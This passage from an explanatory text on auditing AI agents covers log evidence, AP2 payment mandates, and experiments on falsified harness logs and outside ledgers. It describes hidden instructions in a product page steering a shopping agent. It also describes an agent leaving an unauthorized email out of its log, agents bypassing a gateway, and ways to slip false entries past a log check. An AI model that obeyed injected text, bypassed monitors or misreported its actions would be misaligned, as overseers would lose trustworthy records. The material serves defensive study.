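For example, in w₁ the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In w₂ it also sends email c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both worlds, so an auditor who has only that log can't tell which world she is in. The gateway's log would contain c only in w₂. If she has the gateway's log showing c and a complete log of grants with none for c, she can conclude that the claim is false.

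The set of possible worlds depends on what we assume about those who write the records. The model assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its records but never records an action it didn't take. It assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't change their records. It also assumes that if the server logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.

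The first of three corollaries concerns coverage. Suppose that in every world the agent could have sent one more policy-violating email without changing the independent records that the rule reads. Then a sound rule can never return "supported". If we add such an email to a world where the claim is true, and the agent omits it from its log, the records stay the same but the claim becomes false. By the lemma, the verdict is therefore "undecidable" in both worlds.

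The second corollary concerns authorization. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email with its recipient and attachment, but the independent records don't show this approval for one of the emails. Then any world where the claim is true has a twin in which nobody approved that email. The independent records can be the same in both worlds because they never showed the approval, and so can the agent's log, including any entry for an approval click. The rule therefore again can't return "supported". The proof relies on the model's assumption that the audited party never invents an action but can record an approval that nobody gave.

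The third corollary is that seals don't help the auditor distinguish the worlds if the agent's log contains a and b in both. The log's signatures and hash chain are then valid in both worlds, and an outside checkpoint of those entries matches in both. The first corollary therefore still applies when the records she reads include the seals.

The claim that every email in scope had a valid grant is easier to refute than to support. The auditor can refute it with one email that she knows is in scope, such as tx-23, and a grant log complete enough to show that no grant covered that email. To support it, she needs evidence about every email in scope, including any that the agent left out of its log. The conditions in the corollaries are necessary for supporting the claim, but they might not be sufficient.

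### Where the assumptions could fail

All three logs come from inside the firm. The identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the gateway log. Both are independent of the team that runs the agent, which is enough if the firm is auditing that team. But the firm itself made the public claim, so for a customer or a regulator the whole firm is the audited party. The firm could omit an email from all three logs, so by the first corollary the logs could not support the claim.

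*AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard issued by the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, similarly treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. Auditors should also test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, or the company's controls over that accuracy and completeness. The recipients' mail servers would be an outside source for the March emails, but the auditor would first have to know who the recipients were.

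Even an accurate gateway records only what passes through it. An agent with web access might bypass it by sending a document from a webmail account, much as the models in Kodathala's tests bypassed a gateway by using built-in tools. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, puts outside witnesses at five points, including tool calls and messages between agents. Each witness numbers its entries in sequence, so an omission leaves a visible gap. This works only on channels that have a witness, and the design assumes that no other channels exist.

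The assumption that the audited party never invents an action matters most for tx-23. The gateway shows that the email was sent from an account that people may also use, which is why the fourth email stayed undecidable. Only the agent's own log ties tx-23 to the agent. Suppose an employee leaked the file to the press from that account, then added an entry to the agent's log to shift the blame. The three logs would look the same as in State C, but the agent would not have sent the email, so it would not count against the claim.

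The assumption is reasonable for most such entries because a firm rarely has reason to invent evidence that it broke its own policy. But an employee with something to hide may have a reason, and Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a harness's sealed log contained fabrications. They recommend having the gateway record which program sent each email, to resolve cases like the fourth email. That record would also give the verdict on tx-23 stronger support.

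### Would more approvals help?

Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough, and they reply with the third corollary. The second is that logging under Article 12 is enough, and they reply that the article doesn't name the records or writers that would settle a claim. The third is that a person should approve every action one at a time. They reply that this may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes, and that a grant for a defined batch is still checkable.

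Some evidence suggests that people approve too readily. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic was explaining why the agent now asks less often, and most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has more direct evidence. When the software asked participants about actions as they came up, they approved 96 of the 238 that overreached.

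But in the same study's initial sample of 94 people, those who relied on permission policies they had written themselves in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided at run time. People might do better with a grant under P-7, which is narrower than a general policy because it lists exact files and one recipient. Still, the reply from Zhao and colleagues establishes only that an auditor can check a batch grant, not that people think harder before approving one.

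People may also have too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run. A grant screen that identified an attachment only by its hash would be just as hard to judge. P-7 doesn't require the screen to display the document, and none of the three logs records what Alvarez saw. The server could log the screen's contents, but this would show only what Alvarez had a chance to read.

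The records for tx-19 all exist and agree, but they don't show whether Alvarez read the document closely or mistook it for another draft. In a scenario from *Auditable Agents*, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and a person then approves a modified one. If that happened with tx-19, Alvarez may not have known about the first attempt, and the grant would look the same either way. The auditor could ask Alvarez, but the PCAOB doesn't consider answers from a company's own staff sufficient evidence by themselves. The worksheet for the March claim therefore lists what Alvarez "understood or intended" as out of reach.

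## A signed payment mandate: proof of consent and its limits

In the March emails, the evidence of approval stayed on the firm's servers. A shop that gets an order from a stranger's agent can't see records kept that way, and neither can the card network. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a document called a mandate, and the agent presents it to the shop and to the companies that handle the payment. Each of them can check the signature itself.

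AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current version of the protocol. Google released it while handing the protocol over to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We're Donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). In April 2026 the alliance announced that it would develop specifications for agents' purchases, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group responsible. In September the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still urging the industry to establish open standards (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

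Descriptions from 2025 refer to intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2 has only two types, checkout mandates and payment mandates, and either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has not yet chosen, while a closed mandate covers one particular purchase.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Moreno asks a shopping agent to buy good road-running shoes from Trackside, an online shop, as soon as a pair costs less than $120. He won't be present when the agent buys them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes what happens next.

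To turn Moreno's request into terms, the agent finds three suitable pairs in Trackside's catalog, R1, R2 and R3, and drafts two open mandates. One allows it to buy any one of the three pairs, and the other allows it to pay Trackside up to $119.99. (AP2 limits include the maximum itself, so "under $120" becomes 11,999 cents.) Moreno sees both mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software without a language model. He confirms with his fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates with his key. Both contain the agent's public key, so only the agent can use them.

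A week later R3 drops to $119. The agent puts a pair in the cart, and Trackside signs the checkout, which commits it to supplying those shoes at that price. The agent then signs two closed mandates with its own key. By the end, the purchase has produced these documents:

| Document | Signer | Main contents | Contains the hash of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Moreno | One pair from R1, R2 or R3, sold by Trackside | None of the others |
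| Open payment mandate | Moreno | Up to $119.99, paid to Trackside | Open checkout mandate |
| Checkout | Trackside | One pair of R3 for $119, with return terms | None of the others |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Acceptance of this checkout | Checkout; open checkout mandate |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | $119 to Trackside from Moreno's card | Checkout; open payment mandate |
| Checkout receipt | Trackside | Order accepted | Closed checkout mandate |
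| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment accepted | Closed payment mandate |

The hashes stop anyone from recombining the documents. A thief who copies the closed payment mandate can't use it to buy a television, because the mandate contains the hash of the checkout for the shoes. If Trackside changes the price after the agent has signed, the new checkout has a different hash and the mandates no longer match it.

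Each company checks its part before the money moves. Moreno's digital wallet compares the payment with his limits and releases a payment token, which the agent passes to Trackside. Trackside checks that R3 is on Moreno's list and that the closed mandate matches its latest checkout. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout.

### What each party can prove

If Moreno denies having authorized any purchase, Trackside can produce the checkout mandates. If Trackside charges $139, Moreno can produce the checkout that Trackside signed for $119. If the agent had bought a pair that wasn't on the list, the open checkout mandate would show that it had exceeded its authority. The documents settle these disputes well because they are all about terms that somebody signed. They don't settle a dispute about delivery, such as a claim that Trackside sent an empty box, because the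 receipts show only that the companies accepted the order and the payment.

The agent receives all seven documents, so the company that runs it may be able to produce the whole set. The other companies each see only part of it. To protect the buyer's privacy, the agent must show a company only the parts of an open mandate that the company needs. Trackside therefore sees R3 on the list but only hashes of R1 and R2. The card network may see the payment mandates, which contain the price and a hash of the checkout but don't identify the shoes. To find out what Moreno bought, the network has to ask Trackside or the agent for the checkout mandate. AP2 has no automatic way to request one, and it leaves dispute procedures and the storage of evidence to others.

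The signature may also come from the company that provides the agent. AP2 lets this provider sign the open mandates with its own key after obtaining the user's consent on its own screen. Trackside then relies on the provider's word that Moreno agreed. If Moreno later blames the provider's agent, the main evidence of his consent comes from the company he is accusing. AP2 does require the provider to prevent the agent from accessing that key.

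### The $119 shoes

The soles of the shoes wear through in a month, and Moreno learns that R1, a much better pair, was on sale for $118 on the day of the purchase. He disputes the payment.

Every check passes. Moreno's key signed the open mandates, Trackside's key signed the checkout, the agent's key signed the closed mandates, and all the hashes match. R3 was on the list, Trackside was the permitted shop, and $119 is below the limit. According to AP2's documentation, a card network can compare the details of a dispute with what the agent and the buyer agreed to. Here the two match, since Moreno doesn't deny any of the terms. He complains that he asked for good shoes and the agent chose bad ones, and no signature covers that choice.

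AP2's standard limits cover details such as the shop, products, amount, payment method and date, but not quality. The open mandate lists each product by identifier and title, and the shop compares only the identifier. If the agent had titled R3 "premium cushioned road shoe", the purchase would still have passed.

The agent may have bought R3 because R1 was out of stock in Moreno's size for an hour that afternoon. It may have misread the reviews. Or R3's product page may have contained instructions, invisible to a human shopper, for shopping agents to prefer it. The seven documents would be identical in all three cases, so by the lemma from Zhao and colleagues, no sound rule based only on these documents can determine which explanation is true.

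### Hidden instructions in a product page

The last of these possibilities is prompt injection, as in the small print on the Northgate invoice. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it looks up as text in the same context, and may follow instructions from either. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* notes that the security organization OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models.

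Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested it against a shopping system they built on the 2025 version of AP2. Four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, acted as the shopper's assistant, the merchant, the payment processor and the holder of the user's payment details. The request was always for outdoor basketball shoes. In one condition the product descriptions were ordinary, and in the other a dishonest merchant had hidden instructions in one product's description. The merchant had no access to keys, signatures or payment systems.

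The mandates remained valid throughout, even though the manipulated product came first in all 10 trials with hidden instructions. In the 10 ordinary trials, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. In 6 of the manipulated trials, the ranking plainly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other 4, the product partly suited the request, so the influence was harder to separate from a reasonable choice.

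These are small numbers for one request and one model, now well behind the best, so they don't give a rate for today's shopping agents. Debi and colleagues also measured which product the agent ranked first, not which one a person bought. In the version they tested, the user approves the final cart, and an attentive buyer might have picked something else. But the experiment shows that hidden text can change an agent's choice without invalidating any signature.

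If a buyer had accepted the top result, the signed record would have contained the product, the price and the buyer's approval, as it would after an honest recommendation. It would not have contained the ranking or the products the agent passed over. It might not have contained the hidden text either, since the sample checkout in AP2's documentation includes the product's identifier, title and price, but not its description. The dishonest merchant would also have been in a strong position in any dispute, because it would have had a valid mandate for the sale it had manipulated.

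Debi and colleagues could identify the cause because they ran the same request with and without the hidden text. Someone investigating a real purchase would need the product pages as the agent read them, and would then need to run a similar comparison.

In a second attack, a malicious user tried to talk the agents into disclosing other customers' data and succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. Mandates authorize purchases, so a disclosure like this wouldn't appear in one.

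### Consent to terms, or intent?

Google announced AP2 by describing mandates as "verifiable proof of a user's instructions", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*. The documentation for version 0.2 goes further and promises proof of the user's intent, which it presents as an answer to agents that misinterpret requests or invent product details.

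Before Moreno left, the agent had to restate his request as it understood it, and he had to approve it. If it had written $210 instead of $120, he could have caught the mistake. A payment network mostly needs to know whether the cardholder agreed to pay this shop this amount. A mandate is much better evidence of that than a stored card number, which shows only that someone had the number.

But the agent wrote the terms. Moreno asked for good shoes, and the agent translated "good" into three product identifiers. If hidden text on R3's page got R3 onto that list, Moreno signed a list that had already been manipulated. His signature shows that he accepted R3 as one of the options, but not that R3 was what he had in mind.

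AP2's security analysis supports this narrower reading. It assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If a malicious page steers an agent toward a bad product, the analysis relies on the merchant's signature to fix what is on offer and the user's limits to cap the loss, in Moreno's case at $119.99. This is a sensible way to design a payment system around an unreliable agent, but it provides proof of consent to stated terms, which is weaker than proof of intent.

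Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft at version 0.1, has a similar structure and the same gap. It uses up to three layers of signed documents. The provider of the user's payment credential vouches for the user's key, and the user signs either a final purchase or a set of limits. If the user signs limits, the agent signs the purchase it makes. The limits last from 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent's signed purchase lasts about five minutes. Software enforces the amount, payee and merchant, but not the product's name, brand, color or size, which only provide context.

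Mastercard introduces the scheme by complaining that nobody can verify whether an agent's actions reflect the user's wishes, but it guarantees only evidence that those actions were "within the scope delegated by a human user". That fairly describes what the signatures prove, and the purchase of Moreno's shoes would pass under Mastercard's scheme too. According to an individual Internet-Draft on the IETF's tracker, Verifiable Intent's limits also don't tie a purchase to the state of the world when the agent makes it. Whether R1 was in stock that afternoon is part of that state.

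EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments made by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the companies involved in a payment access to what the consumer authorized. This would help a card network that now sees only a hash of the checkout, but it wouldn't show why the agent chose R3.

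### What stricter terms and confirmation settle

If Moreno had listed only R1, an attempt to buy R3 would have failed Trackside's check, however persuasive the hidden text was. But he would then have had to choose the shoes himself, which was most of the work he wanted the agent to do.

AP2 also allows new kinds of limit if someone specifies the data format and an exact procedure for checking them. A minimum score of 4.5 stars on a named review site would qualify, if the site supplied the score in a form that Trackside could check. Trackside would have to support the new limit, because under AP2 a limit fails if the checker doesn't recognize it. The record could then show whether R3 had the required score, but not whether R3 was good, because nobody can write an exact procedure for checking that, and a dishonest merchant can buy reviews.

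The other remedy is to have Moreno approve the purchase himself before the agent pays. A shop can force this by returning an error that requires the user's direct approval, for example when the request doesn't name a specific product. Moreno then signs closed mandates for R3 at $119, and he can no longer plausibly say that he agreed only to a list.

This assumes that the screen displayed what he signed. AP2's specification treats verified mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". But in one of the documentation's sample requests, the agent supplies the confirmation screen's text and the mandate as separate items. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well the screen software checks that they match. Like Alvarez's approval of an email, the signed mandate also can't show how carefully Moreno read.

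Even a user who reads carefully confirms only the product he is shown. Debi and colleagues attacked the version of AP2 in which the user approves the cart, but they manipulated the agent earlier, when it was deciding what to recommend. Moreno could truthfully say that he agreed to R3 because the agent had ranked it first. The mandate would show that he agreed, but checking the rest of his statement would take the ranking and the product pages behind it, and AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep either.

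## A harness made to write falsely: an experiment on sealed records

The ranking that put R3 in front of Moreno, and the product pages behind it, would normally pass through the shopping agent's harness. If the harness logged and sealed them, he could ask to see the log, but he would be relying on the harness to have recorded what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what the seal can establish when the harness records something false.

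The experiment used aider, an open-source harness for programming agents, with a hash chain added to its log and a change to the code that writes the model's replies there. In 14 runs, the altered harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing statement that the model had not written, which said that the model had rerun the failing test and the whole test suite, and that "every test passes". The hash chain verified on all 28 logs.

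This was predictable from how a hash chain works, because the harness sealed the false logs itself and nobody changed them afterward. But the result helps in interpreting the detection rates that designers of sealed logs report. In its own tests, *Agent Flight Recorder* detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms, but all of those attacks came after the recorder had sealed the entries. Aider's chain detected none of the falsification that happened before sealing.

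### Sixteen frameworks, and a gap nobody planned

Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks had nothing similar. The other three kept an append-only log written by the harness itself, and one of these logs had a checksum that the harness also computed.

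Language models made these judgments. Claude Sonnet 5 assessed each framework three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. Another model looked for files it might have missed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the survey and also found no such record. Human annotators checked some of the verdicts on other features and agreed with 26 of 33, just short of the researchers' 80% standard. People checked only one of the sixteen verdicts on outside records. It was for aider, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had given partial credit, and they agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 that aider kept no such record. The survey left out closed-source products such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects were nearly dormant.

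One of the frameworks, the widely used research harness SWE-agent, lost information even without interference. It accepts one tool call per turn. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained an argument it does not accept. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved log lacked calls the model had made. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing: 21 that the model had sent in batches, 14 with a rejected argument, and two that the researchers could not explain.

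Such a log can still be right about what the agent did, since the harness refused the calls it leaves out. But it doesn't show that the model attempted those calls, or that it read the refusals before its next step. A reviewer who reran the model from this log would therefore give it a different input from the one it originally received.

Of 365 unaltered logs in the study, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from a log alone whether it is one of the 33.

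A log can also contain more than the model received. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) measured a harness that cut long tool results at a fixed point, which destroyed a third of all tool results before the model saw them. One list of software containers reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while the list next to it in the same result did so in 99.3%. Two of the seven frameworks the paper surveyed cut tool output the same way. In the *Hearsay* runs, a harness called cline sometimes cut a result to 8,000 characters before sending it to the model, but logged the full text. If such a cut removed the small print on Northgate's invoice, the reviewer would still find it in the log and might blame it for the payment, although the model had never read it.

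### What a reader can get from the log

To measure whether a careful reader could notice that something is wrong, Dai and colleagues set fourteen programming tasks. Eight used small code bases and invented data to recreate failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software bugs. Each of five harnesses ran Claude Sonnet 5 on every task twice, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each.

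Three models then acted as examiners. Each saw one run at a time, with the harness's log and two items from the researchers' own software: the failing test's output before the run and the changes to the code at the end. The examiner had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the code, and say whether anyone had altered the log. For the last question, the researchers had copied 115 logs and, in each copy, deleted an entry, rewrote one or added a false one.

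The examiners also had to quote their evidence and classify it. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. In one log, a tool's output confirming that a test file was unchanged counts as corroborated, but the model's later statement, "All checks pass", does not. This standard is generous, because the harness also recorded the tool's output.

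| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

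The first column shows that the logs are useful. With only the final code, the models named the fault in 3% to 17% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did just as well with the log alone as with the two extra items. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence", which is too dismissive if the aim is to find a bug and no one has a reason to make the harness falsify its logs. The exact percentages depend on the grading, though. Three models graded the answers by majority vote, and the strictest grader alone would have given 72%, 59% and 49%.

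The examiners were much worse at judging what their answers rested on, overstating the corroborated share of their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. Before a further set of runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overstate by at least 10 points, and it overstated by 30. An auditor who uses a model to summarize a log therefore can't rely on the model to identify which parts of its summary have independent support.

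None of the readers was good at spotting altered logs. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the most altered logs, but it also flagged two in five of the honest ones. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 logs, 100 of them false. At these rates, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 49 false logs and 47 honest ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag about 85 false logs and 375 honest ones.

These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier tampering would be easier to notice. The researchers revised their altering script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could pick the altered copy from a pair only 57.5% of the time, close to chance. The twenty people who judged the logs were volunteers the researchers knew. Professional auditors or stronger models might do better.

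Skill helps less when the harness has left something out. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs from the first experiment were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged as unfaithful 7 of the 14 logs that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The invented statement was easier to detect because the log contained no test output to support it, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it in all 14 cases. But when asked only what had happened in the run, the same model quoted the statement as the agent's own report all 14 times.

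### A ledger outside the harness

Whatever a harness writes in its log, it still has to send requests to the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues put recorders at both points. At the model boundary, a proxy stores every request and reply. At the environment boundary, a monitor logs every program that starts and every file that changes. These entries form a ledger, which is independent in the sense that the harness can't write to it. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public time-stamping service dates its latest hash. Another small program copies the harness's log as it grows, so that a later edit would show up.

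*AgentSight* (2025) had already described a monitor at these two boundaries. The monitor uses eBPF, a technology for running small, checked programs inside an operating system's core, to read an agent's encrypted traffic and watch its actions. Dai and colleagues added a systematic comparison of the monitor's record with the harness's own log.

The comparison works on units. A unit is one passage of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. A program first looks for every unit of the ledger in the log, then for every unit of the log in the ledger. Here is an invented example:

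| Ledger | Harness's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model: "The bug is in the date parser" | No such entry | Omission |
| No such entry | Model: "Every test passes" | Fabrication |
| Test output: 1 failed | Test output: 1 passed | Rewrite |

Checking in only one direction would miss either the first row or the second. The program also needs a short list of exemptions, because a harness legitimately writes some text of its own, such as error messages. The exemptions depend on a unit's position in the log, not its content, because a dishonest harness could otherwise put the exempt words into a false entry.

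This comparison requires no judgment from a reader. That matters because when Dai and colleagues simply gave the examiners the ledger along with the log of the original 140 runs, the rate at which the examiners named the fault changed by two points or less.

### How many falsehoods the comparison found

The comparison found all 28 of the falsehoods that aider's hash chain had missed. That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor would have to apply fixed rules to a log that she had never seen, so they ran harder tests on runs with other models:

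| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate in the first row is hard to interpret. Most of the 37 alarms had the same harmless cause. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so it never appears in the model traffic. The researchers had exempted such outputs for one log format, and they extended the exemption to two more formats after reading these logs. With every exemption in place, only one false alarm remained, but by then they had fitted the rules to the data.

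The second test removes that doubt, because Dai and colleagues fixed the rules and exemptions, and recorded a hash of them, before the first run. The comparison reported missing units in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatches, since the program flagged all 199 unaltered logs when the researchers compared them with the ledger of a different task.

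The third row of the table uses a corrected figure. The scoring script registered for the last harness, opencode, couldn't read opencode's database properly and found only 3 of 8 omissions. After correction, it found all 8.

Some of the misses point to real gaps in the checks. In the GPT-5.5 runs, one alteration changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool output, which the exemption covers. The check for fabrications also doesn't cover the prompts the harness writes, since no outside party witnesses them.

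To look for more, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip one false entry past the check in each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but the other 35, which repeated a genuine sentence from the same run, all passed. This is a serious gap, because a true "all tests pass" from early in a run becomes false when someone copies it after a later failure. A stricter version of the check lets each ledger entry support only one log entry. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from cline.

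All of this depends on who runs the ledger. The experiment kept the harness away from it, but the operator of the whole system could still rewrite it. A company that ran both the Northgate agent and its ledger would again be vouching for itself, as with the March emails, where all three logs came from inside the firm.

The model's provider is one outside witness. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. *VCT* (2026) proposes a firmer record for conversations with language models, in which the provider and the user both sign each update so that neither can later deny it.

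### When the harness deceives the model as well

A dishonest harness can also give the model the same false information that it puts in the log. The ledger's copy of the model traffic will then contain the falsehood too, so the comparison will find no mismatch.

Dai and colleagues built this case with a small harness called mini-swe-agent. When the task's test failed, their code replaced the output with a passing result before it reached the model or the log. This happened in 11 of 14 runs; the other three had no failing result to replace. The environment monitor still exposed the falsehood. Every program returns an exit code to the operating system when it stops, and a failing test returns a different code from a passing one. A check of these codes flagged all 11 altered runs and none of 14 ordinary ones.

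The model fixed the bug anyway in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the bug remained when it had only the log. When it also had the ledger, it reported both bugs as fixed. Two runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an outside record can mislead a reader who takes everything in it as fact.

An auditor needs the exit code, in one half of the ledger, to find out whether the test passed. The false output in the other half, the model traffic, may be better evidence of why the agent stopped working on the bug, because that is what the model read.

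### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Exit codes and file changes suit programming agents. But for the Northgate payment, the event that matters took place at the bank, where a monitor on the company's computer can't detect it. The bank would have to supply its own record.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called Sello. The agent gives the bank an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The bank checks the token, makes or refuses the payment, and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so only the owner can read it, signs it with the bank's key, and submits it to a public append-only log. The owner later searches the log for receipts with the token's hash, then checks and decrypts them.

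The protection a receipt offers depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness, which is the software that runs the agent, signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model can't reach. This exposes a model that cites a call it never made, but doesn't protect against a dishonest harness. In *CATP* (2026), receipts come from the machine that authorizes the agent's actions, and the paper acknowledges that a receipt "cannot independently prove the host's execution order or honesty". Under Sello, the bank signs the receipt, so a company can't forge it even if it controls the agent, the harness and every log on its own servers.

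Moreno's purchase already produced something similar, because the shop and the payment processor each signed a receipt. But those receipts went to the agent, so the agent could lose or withhold them. Sello's public log is meant to prevent this.

The receipts can still be incomplete. An agent leaves no receipt when it acts through a service outside the scheme or without calling any service. Figuera also points out that the log's operator could return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass every check. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services submit receipts to several logs. A service could also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt. The bank sees only that somebody used the token, so its receipt can't show whether the model or an employee made the request.

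Sello has had much less testing than the ledger. Figuera found that creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond, but ran no experiments with agents. In the May 2026 draft, Figuera reports no adoption and concedes that services have no reason to issue receipts. One suggestion is for payment systems to settle only transactions that come with a receipt. That would pressure services much as browsers pressure certificate issuers under Certificate Transparency.

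### Words on the ledger

The transcript of the Northgate payment has a sentence in which the model seems to explain the payment by the due date and the approved supplier. After the aider experiment, the reviewer can't assume that the model wrote that sentence, even if the log's seal verifies. She could check it against a ledger kept at the model boundary. If the sentence is also in the ledger and the provider's copy matches, the model wrote it.

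The ledger can't show that the sentence is true, and Dai and colleagues scored it accordingly. An entry with the agent's words counted as support for a claim about what the agent had said, but not for a claim about what was wrong with the code. Most of what the examiners quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, so adding the ledger barely changed the share of their evidence that was corroborated. That share rose by 5 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and fell slightly for the other two.

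The sentence is no better as evidence of the agent's reasons. Figuera suggests using receipts to show what the outside world saw and existing monitoring tools to show what the agent "thought" it was doing. But those tools store prompts and reasoning text, and the reasoning text records only what the model wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves out reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because the text's form varies between providers.

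The ledger does help in investigating the agent's reasons, because a reviewer can use it to prepare a counterfactual rerun. The harness's log may lack refusals that the model read, or include text that the harness cut before the model could read it. The ledger has the request as the harness sent it, so a reviewer who wants to delete the small print and run the model again can start from the text the model received.

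## The Horizon prosecutions: sealed audit data that misled courts

Horizon, the accounting system of the British Post Office, contained no AI. The technology company Fujitsu ran it, and from 2000 it recorded the sales, payments, stock and cash in every branch. Its errors were unplanned, unlike the false records that researchers made the harness write in the aider experiment, and prosecutors used extracts from its sealed archive as evidence against people. Subpostmasters ran branches under contract, and the Post Office usually held them responsible if a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated. It prosecuted hundreds of them.

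### From the counter to the archive

Horizon had two main versions. In Legacy Horizon, which lasted until 2010, a counter wrote each transaction to its own disk and later sent a copy to Fujitsu's data centers. Gerald Barnes, a Fujitsu developer, describes the next steps in *Second Witness Statement of Gerald Barnes* (2023). One program copied the transactions into files, and another moved the files to an audit server, which sealed each file with a hash function called MD5 and recorded the date.

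Horizon Online replaced it in 2010. According to *Horizon Online Data Integrity for Post Office Ltd* (Jenkins, 2012), a technical paper by a senior Fujitsu engineer, each counter created a new signing key when a clerk logged on. The counter signed every auditable message and numbered the messages consecutively. Overnight, Fujitsu copied the messages into files, which it then sealed.

| | Legacy Horizon | Horizon Online |
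|---|---|---|
| Protection for each message | Checksum against accidental damage | Digital signature made at the counter |
| Check for missing messages | Consecutive numbers for each counter | Consecutive numbers for each counter |
| Seal on the stored file | MD5 hash | MD5 hash |
| Usual time of sealing | The next day | The next day |

When Fujitsu retrieved a file, its software recomputed the hash and compared it with the original hash, which was stored in a separate database. Fujitsu ran that database too, so there was no outside check. Cryptographers had shown in 2004 how to make two files with the same MD5 hash, but none of the failures described here depended on that weakness.

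In Horizon Online, a branch's accounts came from working tables, not from the sealed files. The system filled these tables from the same messages that it sealed, so an error in the tables could produce a false shortfall and leave the sealed message intact. Jenkins argued that anyone could detect this by recalculating the accounts from the archive, but also wrote that Fujitsu had no tools to do so.

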